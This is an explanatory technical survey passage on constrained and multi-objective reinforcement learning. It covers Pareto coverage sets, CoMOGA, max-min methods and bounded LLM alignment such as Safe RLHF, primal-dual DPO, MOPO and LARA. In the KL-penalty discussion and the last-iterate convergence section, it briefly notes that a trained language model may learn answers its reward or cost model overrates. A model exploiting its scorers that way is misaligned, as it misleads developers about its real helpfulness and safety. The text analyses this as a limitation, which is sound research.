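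A multiplier from a training run can misstate the trade-off rate, which is the main reward lost per unit of tightening in the bound. In the run worked by hand in the previous section, the multiplier averages 0.85 over each cycle, which overstates the rate because the step size is large. With the normalised multipliers of Roy and colleagues, the rate is λₖ/λ₀, provided that the main reward is not weighted by the success constraint's multiplier. If λₖ is 0.3 and λ₀ is 0.4, the rate is 0.75. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost during training, so their multipliers do not equal the rate, and the slope of the plotted curve is a better guide.

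The correct multiplier for a constraint does not always work as a weight. Ramirez and colleagues give an example outside CMDPs: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the minimum is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75. Relaxing the limit to 0.61 lowers the minimum by about 0.0076, consistent with the multiplier. But minimising cos x + 0.75 sin x without the limit gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, which violates the limit. Every weight below 1 gives the same result, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, where cos x is 1. A multiplier method can find the constrained solution, but only with an extra damping term that needs tuning.

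## When is a set of Pareto-optimal policies the better choice?

A designer who sets a bound before training sees the trade-off between the objectives only afterwards, and the Lagrange multiplier describes it only near that bound. The designer can instead train policies for many trade-offs and let someone choose one after seeing what each achieves.

### Preferences that are unknown, disputed or changing

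Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios. Their example is a public transport system that should have short travel times and low pollution costs.

In the unknown weights scenario, the operator will eventually know the right weights, but not in time for training. Suppose the operator has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes every day. If planning takes longer than a day, it makes sense to compute a set of policies in advance that includes a best one for every price. In the five-action example, the safety weight corresponds to the price, and storing policies A, B and C is enough.

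In the decision support scenario, nobody can state the weights. For example, a new train line might spoil a beautiful view, and committee members may disagree about how much the view is worth. They can still choose from a set of finished policies. Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing between actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. Someone who doesn't know whether a unit of safety is worth 0.75 units of task return may find it easy to choose between policies with (return, safety) values of (10, 2) and (7, 6).

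In the known weights scenario, someone can state the preferences before training, so a single policy is enough. A single policy is also enough for a CMDP whose bounds come from a law or a contract, because those bounds are known before training.

*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) criticises the usual way of building a single reward, in which an engineer adjusts rewards and penalties until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer tries only a few of the possible rewards, so they may miss a much better policy. For example, researchers got acceptable results when they trained a wet-clutch controller with a single reward, but a later study found better policies by comparing several ways of combining the clutch's speed and smoothness. The engineer also makes decisions that belong to others, such as how much flood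 risk a government should accept in return for more hydroelectric power.

Both criticisms also apply to bounds that an engineer has guessed, but some of the guide's other arguments are not reasons to avoid bounds. One is that separate estimates for each objective can explain a decision better than a single value function. If a robot breaks a vase, a single value function shows only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate estimates could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. A CMDP also keeps its objectives separate, so it allows the same explanation. Hayes and colleagues also point out that doubling the weight on power output may not double the output. A lower bound set at twice the current output would express the goal of doubling it directly.

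Changing preferences are a stronger reason to prefer a set. A commuter who normally wants a cheap journey may need a reliable one before an important meeting, and a set of policies lets them switch without new training. Switching can still be expensive. In military purchasing, another example from the guide, a new government may want a different plan, but even if that plan is ready, the government has to pay to cancel orders and retrain personnel.

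### How large does the set have to be?

A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every preference w that the user might have. A policy is best for w if its return vector V has the highest score f(V, w) of any policy. To exclude useless policies, Roijers and colleagues also require each policy in the set to be best for some w.

The size of the set depends on which preferences users might have. In the five-action example, A, B and C form a coverage set if all users have fixed exchange rates between objectives. This is a convex coverage set, because it only has to cover weighted sums. If policies must be deterministic and we know only that users prefer more of each objective to less, the set needs E as well. The larger set is a Pareto coverage set, which means that every possible policy either is dominated by a policy in the set or has the same return vector as one.

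Roijers and colleagues illustrate the difference between convex and Pareto coverage sets with a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three locations. Two locations have one mineral each, and the third has smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies two groups of customers, even if no pair of prices makes it the most profitable. A Pareto coverage set must include this location, which a convex coverage set can omit.

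Users can still impose bounds after training. A Pareto coverage set contains a solution to every feasible CMDP with the same objectives and permitted policies because, for any solution to that CMDP, some policy in the set does at least as well on every objective.

### The case for one policy with bounds

The main advantage of a CMDP is that it produces one policy. If a team runs 100 test episodes per policy, testing a set of 1,000 policies takes 100,000 episodes instead of 100. The team can test only the policy that somebody selects, but then it has to repeat the test for each new selection.

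Outsiders can also audit a bound. An inspector can check whether the safety return is at least 5 without knowing how the designers value safety. With a set of policies, the inspector also has to find out who may choose from it and whether that person could choose policy A.

A CMDP leaves no choice between policies to make after it is solved. This is useful when software runs unattended, or when its operators have an incentive to sacrifice safety. Roijers and colleagues note that constrained objectives have strict priority, because any policy that meets all the constraints is better than any policy that misses one. That is a reasonable way to treat a legal limit, and it prevents whoever makes the final choice from trading the limit away for another objective.

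### Counting the training runs

Trying every combination of bounds soon becomes impractical. Ten levels on each of three bounded objectives give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 constrained problems. Some will be infeasible, and others will have the same solution. But someone who already knows the bounds has to solve only one problem.

A preference-conditioned policy reduces the number of training runs. It is a single network that takes the state and the user's weights as input. During training, the algorithm draws random weights and rewards the policy according to them. Afterwards, the user can enter any weights without retraining. *BECON* (2026), a paper on preferences and budgets that drift over time, describes training a separate policy for each preference as inefficient and poorly scalable.

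Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, use this approach for problems with a constraint on the final state. One run approximates the front while respecting the constraint. Many algorithms rescale rewards during training. The paper also proves that rescaling each objective's rewards before applying the weights changes the trade-off, while rescaling the weighted sum preserves the user's weights. For example, if the rewards vary by 2 on one objective and by 8 on the other, dividing each by its own variation turns equal weights into weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

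A single network can also handle sudden changes poorly, such as the jump from A to B at a safety weight of 0.75. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff score described earlier. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that each preference then has exactly one best return vector, and that a small change in the preference changes this vector only slightly. The proof requires preferences that stay away from the extremes.

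A preference-conditioned policy still needs testing, because a network that behaves well at 20 preference settings could behave badly at a setting between them.

### What can go wrong with bounds

Somebody has to choose which objective to maximise, and that choice can matter as much as the bounds. With bounds of 4 on task and 5 on safety, maximising the task return gives (7.75, 5). Maximising safety under the same bounds gives (4, 7.8), from a policy that chooses B 40% of the time and C 60%. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that it can be unclear which objectives should be constraints. It adds that bounds are hard to set outside simple problems, and that finding them by trial and error can be unsafe.

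Small changes in a bound can also have large effects. If the policy must be deterministic, raising the safety bound from 6 to 6.01 replaces B with E and lowers the task return from 7 to 4.5. If policies can randomise, the same change lowers the best task return by only 0.017. A small change in the weights can also cause a jump, from A to B, whether or not policies can randomise.

A designer who sets a bound without knowing the Pareto front may also miss a large gain in safety for a small loss in task return. If the five-action example had another action G, with a task return of 9.8 and a safety return of 4, the best policy under a safety bound of 2.5 would choose A 75% of the time and G 25%, for a return vector of (9.95, 2.5). Always choosing G would raise the safety return to 4 and lower the task return by only 0.15. Many designers would accept that exchange if they knew about it.

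The multiplier of 0.1 means that raising the safety bound slightly would reduce the main return by only 0.1 per unit of safety. It doesn't show that this rate stays at 0.1 up to a safety return of 4 and then jumps to 1.4. Solving the CMDP again with a few higher bounds would show this, with much less computation than finding the whole front. This is probably the best option for a designer who has a rough idea of the right bound but isn't sure of it.

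### What Pareto optimality leaves open

Requiring Pareto optimality rules out only dominated policies. Action A is Pareto optimal because no other action has a higher task return, even though its safety return of 2 might be unacceptable to everyone. Pareto optimality is therefore not enough reason to use a policy.

The test also eliminates fewer policies as the number of objectives grows. If 100 policies had returns drawn independently at random, on average about 5 would be Pareto optimal with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four. Real objectives are rarely independent, but a long list is still likely when there are many of them. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis with about 17 objectives for buying a single tank. Choosing from such a list is hard, and some of its policies may differ by negligible amounts.

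Additional assumptions can shorten the list. Roijers and colleagues describe a fairness condition from Perny and colleagues, under which a smaller difference between the returns for two objectives is better if the sum of the returns stays the same. Among the five actions, this leaves only B, which has both the highest sum and the highest worst return. The assumption makes sense for the waiting times of two groups of passengers, but it is hard to justify for task and safety, whose units aren't comparable.

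A front of expected returns can also omit information that matters to the chooser. For example, choosing an action at random once per episode can have the same expected return vector as choosing at random at every step, even though the episodes are very different. In *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) describes the front as a solution for certain decision-makers and develops alternatives, including sets based on the distributions of returns instead of their averages.

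### CoMOGA: a front within the bounds

Bounds can rule out unacceptable policies and let the user choose among the rest. A policy is constrained-Pareto optimal if it meets every bound and no other policy that meets them dominates it. In the five-action example with a safety bound of 5, the constrained front runs from (7.75, 5) through B to C. It excludes A, but the user can still choose more safety than the bound requires.

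*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMOGA, an algorithm that trains one preference-conditioned policy to cover a Pareto front. CoMOGA is designed to avoid gradient conflicts, where an update improves some objectives and makes others worse.

Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by 1 raises objective 1 by 10 and lowers objective 2 by 0.6. Raising the second by 1 raises objective 2 by 0.8 and has no effect on objective 1. With equal weights, the weighted sum improves fastest in the direction (4.7, 0.4). A step in that direction lowers objective 2, because −0.6 × 4.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = −2.5. Objective 1 dominates the update because its gradient is larger.

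CoMOGA instead turns each objective into a temporary constraint:

1. It calculates how much each objective could gain from a step of the maximum permitted length if it were the only objective. With a maximum length of 1, these gains are 10 and 1.
2. It multiplies each gain by the user's weight. Equal weights require gains of at least 5 and 0.5.
3. It finds the smallest step that achieves these gains and keeps every cost within its limit. Without cost limits, this is (0.5, 1).
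4. If the step is too long, it shortens it. The result is (0.45, 0.89), which raises the objectives by 4.5 and 0.45.

If the current policy already violates a limit, CoMOGA leaves the objectives out of that update and only corrects the violation. It repeats the calculation for several randomly drawn preferences, then trains the network to imitate all the updated policies. It calculates new multipliers at every step, so none can build up. For finite problems that satisfy Slater's condition, Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of CoMOGA converges to a constrained-Pareto optimal policy.

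In tests on six tasks with constraints, CoMOGA met all the constraints and had the highest hypervolume on every task. In two of the tasks, a two-legged or four-legged robot had to follow speed commands and save energy while meeting limits on balance, body height and step timing. In the other four, robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. LP3 (the earlier method of Huang and colleagues) and PD-MORL (a method based on weighted sums) each violated a constraint in at least one of the hazard tasks. On six further tasks without constraints, CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on only three.

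In one variant of the algorithm, replacing the temporary constraints with a weighted sum still met the limits but lowered the hypervolume. In another, handling the limits with ordinary multipliers made training unstable. Each result comes from only five runs, and the methods look more clearly separated in the graphs than they are because the shaded bands show only a quarter of the standard deviation.

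Training took 17.5 hours on one of the navigation tasks, compared with 16.7 for PD-MORL and 24.1 for LP3. At 17.5 hours each, the 1,000 constrained problems above would take one computer two years. A run for a single trade-off might well be shorter, but training one network still saves a lot of time.

CoMOGA's main limitation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. A user who wants a wide choice may therefore not get one. Moving along a front from B towards C requires giving up some task return, and CoMOGA's update rule avoids such steps even if the user gives task return a weight of zero.

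CoMOGA can also violate limits during training, since it corrects violations only after they occur. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method for problems where every policy tried during learning must be safe.

### Maximising the worst objective within the bounds

Park and colleagues combine bounds with a rule that selects a single policy. They divide the objectives into two groups, put lower bounds on one group and maximise the lowest return in the other. Nobody has to choose a single objective to maximise, but the objectives in the second group must be comparable.

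Without bounds, this rule chooses B 87.5% of the time and C 12.5% of the time in the five-action example, which gives 6.375 on both objectives. If all the transition probabilities are known, a version of the worst-margin linear programme from an earlier section can find the solution. This version maximises the lowest return in one group and holds the bounds on the other group fixed.

For larger problems, the algorithm learns two kinds of weights. The weights on the bounded objectives work like ordinary multipliers. The weights on the other objectives always add up to 1 and shift toward objectives with low returns. For example, equal weights on task and safety select B, which returns 7 on task and 6 on safety. With a step size of 0.1, the next weights are 0.45 on task and 0.55 on safety. The safety weight keeps rising until it reaches 0.625, where B and C have the same score.

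The algorithm resolves such ties by adding the entropy bonus from an earlier section. A bonus with weight β lowers the worst return by at most β·log|A|/(1−γ), where |A| is the number of actions. For four actions, β = 0.03 and γ = 0.8, this limit is 0.21.

Park and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In a building with 23 temperature zones, it had to maximise comfort on the least comfortable group of floors within an energy limit. A four-legged robot had to move quickly in two directions, one of them with extra friction, while limiting its control effort. A traffic controller had to reduce waiting in the worst of 16 lanes while limiting carbon dioxide emissions. The table gives averages over five runs:

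| Method | Building: energy (limit 180) | Building: worst comfort | Robot: effort (limit 50) | Robot: worst return | Traffic: CO₂ (limit 70,000) | Traffic: worst lane's waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst objective, with limit | 178.7 | 639.8 | 28.3 | 92.2 | 69,147 | 25,229 |
| Average, with limit | 171.4 | 620.9 | 47.8 | 83.0 | 67,887 | 27,830 |
| Average, no limit | 203.7 | 641.5 | 275.3 | 98.8 | 77,757 | 20,434 |

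The fairest baseline maximises the average within the limit. Compared with it, the new method raised the worst return by 3% in the building and 11% for the robot, and reduced waiting in the worst lane by 9%. Most of the gain in the building seems to come from adjusting the comfort weights, because when Park and colleagues fixed them, the same algorithm used 178.1 units of energy and had a worst comfort return of only 626.7. Part of the gain might also come from using more of the permitted energy.

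The robot results are less consistent. When Park and colleagues lowered the effort limit from 50 to 40, average effort rose from 28.3 to 36.5. A stricter limit shouldn't increase effort, so random variation between runs or imperfect training probably affected the results.

In the traffic task, maximising the average without a limit led to 19% less waiting in the worst lane than the new method, but 12% more emissions. The new method finds one policy within the limit and doesn't show how much a slightly higher limit would reduce waiting. Park and colleagues regard methods that find one policy and methods that find many as complementary.

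### Penalising shortfalls gradually

Some writers on AI safety propose combining objectives with a non-linear function that penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains. Extra return on an objective that is already doing well adds less and less to the score, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially. Unlike with a bound, extra return always has some value, and a tiny shortfall counts for less than a large one.

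For example, suppose the targets are 4 on task and 5 on safety, and each objective adds 1 − e^(−x) to the score, where x is the return minus its target. Exceeding a target adds less than 1, but missing it by 3 subtracts 19.1. B scores 1.58, E scores 1.30, D scores 0.39, C scores −5.41 and A scores −18.09.

This ranking avoids two problems with pure feasibility described in an earlier section. B now ranks above D, although both meet the targets. The policy that misses the safety target by 0.01 scores 0.97, so it also ranks above D. The best randomised policy chooses B 81% of the time and C 19%, with returns of 6.07 and 6.56. It stays well above both targets, whereas maximising the task return in a CMDP lowers safety to exactly 5.

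Skalse and Abate define smooth approximations of several other objectives, including maximising the worst return and maximising the number of bounds a policy meets. A parameter controls how close each approximation is. They also outline a learning method for any objective that is a smooth function of the returns.

Someone still has to choose numbers for these functions. If we measure both returns in units ten times as large but keep the same function, A scores 0.10 and D scores 0.05. The function now ranks a policy that misses the safety target by 3 of the original units above one that meets both targets. A designer who can't accept that outcome has to choose a steeper function or keep a strict bound on safety.

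## What happens when language models are trained with bounds?

Units are an even bigger problem with language models, because the returns come from human judgements. A robot's designer can count the steps the robot spends in lava, but nobody can directly measure how helpful or harmful an answer is. Developers therefore train another network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would choose, and a bound on harmlessness applies to the scores from such a model.

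### Scores from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the more helpful one. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the annotator picks y with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. Two answers with the same score are equally likely to win. An answer that scores 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher wins 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

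Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the language model is the policy. Language models normally sample their answers at random, so the objections to randomised policies are weaker here.

Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the penalty: it preserves the quality of the language, and it limits overoptimisation, in which the model learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly.

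### Safe RLHF and its successors

The constrained version of RLHF comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r. The second trains a cost model c, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The problem is then

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

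where E averages over prompts and answers. Harmlessness is the negative of cost, so this is a lower bound of −d on harmlessness.

Because of the KL penalty, the solution may not be Pareto optimal in helpfulness and harmlessness alone. Another model might do better on both but be much further from the starting model.

Safe RLHF uses a multiplier method like those described earlier, in which the algorithm PPO trains the language model on r − λc. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, people also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming).

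There is some evidence that helpfulness and harm need separate models. In the *BeaverTails* (2023) data, helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with whether an answer was safe. The paper also reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs that a cost model assigned to Alpaca-7B's answers to red-team prompts. This result doesn't directly show what people would think of the answers.

Later methods modify Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text, and divides the training signal by 1 + λ so that the weights on reward and cost add to 1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its bound, and adds a guarantee that the model will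 meet it with high probability.

None of these methods has clearly replaced the original, Safe RLHF. In the two comparisons below that include it, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on the safety prompts. Its successors mostly reduce computation or add guarantees.

### Where is zero?

Comparisons depend only on the differences between scores. If two answers have costs of 2 and −1, annotators should pick the first as more harmful 95% of the time. Costs of 7 and 4 give the same probability, so comparisons can't show which pair of costs is right. But if the limit is 0, the second answer is acceptable at a cost of −1 and unacceptable at a cost of 4.

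The unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. This doesn't matter when the goal is to maximise a score, since adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. But an average cost over many prompts is meaningless without a zero point fixed for all of them.

Safe RLHF fixes it with a second kind of label. Annotators also mark each answer as safe or unsafe in its own right. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, state the assumption behind these labels as a formula:

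probability that an annotator marks y as unsafe = σ(c(x, y)).

A cost of 0 therefore means an annotator is equally likely to mark the answer safe or unsafe. The probability of "unsafe" is 27% at a cost of −1 and 98% at a cost of 4, so the costs would no longer fit the data if 5 were added to each. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats the labels as comparisons with a reference answer whose cost is 0, which leads to the same formula.

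A fixed zero on the cost scale makes a cost limit interpretable. Beaver-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF, was trained with a limit of −3. A single answer with that cost has a 5% chance of being labeled unsafe, if the cost model is accurate.

Averaging costs on this scale causes a further problem. Lowering one answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its chance of being labelled unsafe from 0.7% to almost zero. Raising another's from −2 to 3 increases that chance from 12% to 95%. The two changes cancel out in the average cost, although the second matters far more. A bound on the share of unsafe answers, like the frequency bounds in the video games, would not have this problem.

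### Primal-dual DPO

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues reduce this to two models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO relies on a formula for the best policy under a reward r with the KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, an advantage of 0.1 in reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to another as it was at the start. The formula also works in reverse. The change in two answers' relative probability reveals the difference between their rewards, so one can fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

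With a bound, the relevant reward is r − λc, and nobody has compared answers by that mixture. Du and colleagues get around this in three steps:

1. They train a first model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. Its probabilities reveal differences in r.
2. They train a second model, whose probabilities should reveal differences in r − λc. Subtracting these from the differences in r and dividing by λ gives differences in cost, which they fit to the harmfulness comparisons.
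3. They estimate the average cost of the second model's answers, update λ and return to step 2.

For example, suppose that y is ahead of y′ by 2 under the first model and by 0.5 under the second, with λ = 1. The implied cost difference is 1.5, so annotators should find y more harmful 82% of the time. If they do so more often, training lowers y's probability in the second model.

In the theory, an answer's cost is estimated by asking several annotators whether it is safe. If two out of ten mark it as unsafe, the estimated cost is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the violation of the bound both shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, apart from errors due to limited data. As with many primal-dual methods, the guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from all the rounds.

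Most of the experiments instead fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they maximise a weighted sum and have no bound. An adaptive version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and updates λ over 20 training steps, using a published cost model in place of the annotators.

All versions of primal-dual DPO start from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and are trained on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project. They scored better than six other methods on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver-v3 did better, both when scored by reward and cost models and when judged by GPT-4. But training Beaver-v3 took eight large graphics processors, while primal-dual DPO needed one, or four for the adaptive version.

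Du and colleagues also ran the adaptive version with four limits on the average cost:

| Limit on average cost | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

As expected, a looser limit gives more helpful and more harmful answers, but the sizes of the changes are hard to interpret. Raising the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raises helpfulness by 5.7. The harmlessness scores come from a different cost model than the one that enforced the limit, so a score of −3.05 (a cost of 3.05) doesn't show whether the model met its limit of 1.495. Du and colleagues chose 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off, so they had to see the results before choosing the bound.

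The table also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. In another experiment with the same test set and scoring models, a fixed λ of 3 gave a harmlessness score of 10.60 and a helpfulness score of 0.14. Both scores are better than those in the table's first three rows, although the paper claims that adapting λ improves the results significantly. The table may contain an error, so only its general direction deserves much weight.

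### MOPO: bounds on the probability of winning

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO; Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the zero by not using scores. It puts the bound on a probability instead. For example, the bound might require the model's answers to win at least 45% of harmlessness comparisons against answers from a fixed comparison model. Among the models that meet the bound, MOPO looks for the one whose answers win most often on the main objective, again with a KL penalty.

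A probability of winning is easier to understand than a cost of 1.495. It also stays between 0 and 1, so one extremely safe answer can't make up for many unsafe ones. But it measures safety relative to the comparison model, so if that model often gives dangerous answers, an answer can win 60% of the comparisons and still be unsafe.

MOPO learns from existing answers, without generating new ones during training. It gives each answer a weight of

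exp((p + λq)/τ − 1),

where p and q are the answer's probabilities of winning on the main and the bounded objective, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The language model then learns to imitate the answers in proportion to their weights. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, an answer with p = 0.6 and q = 0.7 counts 1.5 times as much as one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3.

Errors in the data affect the main objective and bounded objectives differently. Estimates for the main objective only have to rank answers correctly, but for a bounded objective the value itself matters, since an estimate that is slightly too high can hide a violation of the bound. MOPO therefore applies the bound to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of q.

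In practice, Agnihotri and colleagues don't know suitable bounds in advance, so MOPO regularly resets each bound to a fraction of the model's current value, much as C-MORL does. The experiments therefore test MOPO as a way of moving towards the Pareto front, but not whether it can meet a bound set beforehand.

The main tests use phi-1.5, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, and two tasks, acting as a helpful assistant and summarising Reddit posts. This table shows the average scores for three objectives on 2,000 assistant prompts:

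| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| HaM | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.23 | −0.42 |

MODPO is the baseline closest to a weighted sum, because it combines several reward models into one. Rewards-in-Context gives the model the desired scores in its input, and HaM trains several models to cover as much of the Pareto front as possible. MOPO dominates MODPO, HaM and the version of DPO. It doesn't dominate Rewards-in-Context, which is slightly more harmless, so this table doesn't fully support the paper's claim that MOPO's policies dominate the baselines.

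In a toy problem with a known Pareto front, DPO trained on weighted sums missed large parts of the front, while constrained maximisation came close to recovering it. As explained earlier, weights can reach every point of a front that never bends inwards. DPO must therefore have missed those parts because of the front's shape, the weights tried or the training method.

In a later conference summary, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues list tests on four more models with seven or eight billion parameters and repeat that MOPO consistently dominates the baselines, but the text gives no numbers. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a longer work with a chapter on MOPO, includes results for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves a rigorous theoretical analysis to future work.

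Three of the four researchers behind MOPO work at Google DeepMind, but their paper and the one on primal-dual DPO describe only research experiments, with no use in a commercial model.

### Applying the bound when the model answers

Training has to start again whenever a bound changes. An alternative is to leave the language model as it is and apply the bound while it generates answers.

SITAlign, the method of Chehade and colleagues, maximizes helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. They compared it on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a leading method for combining several objectives during generation, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were more helpful. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties was 22.3% better, and it met the harmlessness threshold. Some gain is expected, because a method with a threshold can trade surplus harmlessness for helpfulness. The result shows that this trade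 works, but it doesn't show that SITAlign is better on both objectives.

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), finds the multiplier λ in advance. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest r − λc. If λ is 0.6, an answer with a helpfulness (r) of 3 and a cost (c) of 4 scores 0.6, while one with a helpfulness of 1.5 and a cost of −1 scores 2.1, so the program returns the second. If λ were 0, it would return the first.

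To find λ, LARA samples several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts. The formula for the best policy, with r − λc in place of r, gives the weight of each answer for any λ, so LARA can estimate the average cost without training anything. Because this average never rises as λ rises, LARA can repeatedly halve the range of possible values until the average cost equals the limit. The best of N answers only approximates the policy in the formula.

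The experiments use two models with three billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. On BeaverTails test prompts, multipliers below the calibrated value broke the limit, and multipliers above it met the limit with an unnecessary loss of helpfulness. A model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. These results confirm that the calibration works, but the experiments measure success with the kind of scores that LARA uses to select answers.

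In a second experiment, LARA with best-of-N had the best trade-off of the methods that leave the language model unchanged, as judged by separately trained reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a variant of DPO for safety training, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall. GPT-4o-mini, the other judge, also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-N were nearly the same for λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.

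Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini mixes up helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible, and Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4. But with another method, CD-Q, which steers the model word by word, GPT-4o-mini did give better harmlessness ratings as λ rose. So it is also possible that picking from N answers by the same model changes their safety less than the cost scores suggest.

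A multiplier from one set of prompts may also be wrong for another. If users ask more dangerous questions than the calibration set contains, the average cost can exceed the limit. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher multipliers, though they have no theoretical guarantee for this.

### A stable final model

A developer releases one model, usually the last one from training, so a guarantee about the average over all rounds is of limited use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies the optimistic updates described earlier to RLHF. The KL penalty gives each multiplier a single best policy, as the entropy bonus did, but ordinary updates can still oscillate.

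They prove that if every update is exact and the policy can be any distribution over answers, the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. For a neural network, the policy and multiplier are only guaranteed to end up within some distance of the best solution the network can represent. That distance depends partly on the lowest probability the network gives to any possible answer. This probability is extremely small for a long text, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

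Li and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B with the PKU-SafeRLHF data. In this version, only the multiplier's update is optimistic. It replaces the current violation with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the average cost was 1 above the limit in the last step and is 0.6 above it now, the update uses 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the multiplier rises more slowly as the model approaches the limit.

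The optimistic method produced a model that met the limit and had a competitive helpfulness score, while ordinary updates produced a less safe model. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, and smaller steps might have narrowed the gap. They also scored the final answers with the same reward and cost models they used in training, so the experiment shows that the optimistic method optimises those scores more reliably, but it can't rule out that the trained model learned to exploit mistakes in the reward and cost models.

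### Safe on average, harmful on some prompts

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to the average cost, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* defines an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most 0. A model can meet the average limit and still give many answers that are unsafe by this definition.

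One way to bound each answer is to count only the part of its cost that lies above the limit. Suppose the answers to four prompts have costs of −4, −3, 1 and 2, with a limit of 0. Their average is −1, so the constraint in Safe RLHF would be met and the multiplier would fall. Counting only the excess gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 0.75, so training continues to push the last two costs down. CMDP theory has the same distinction between soft and hard violation.

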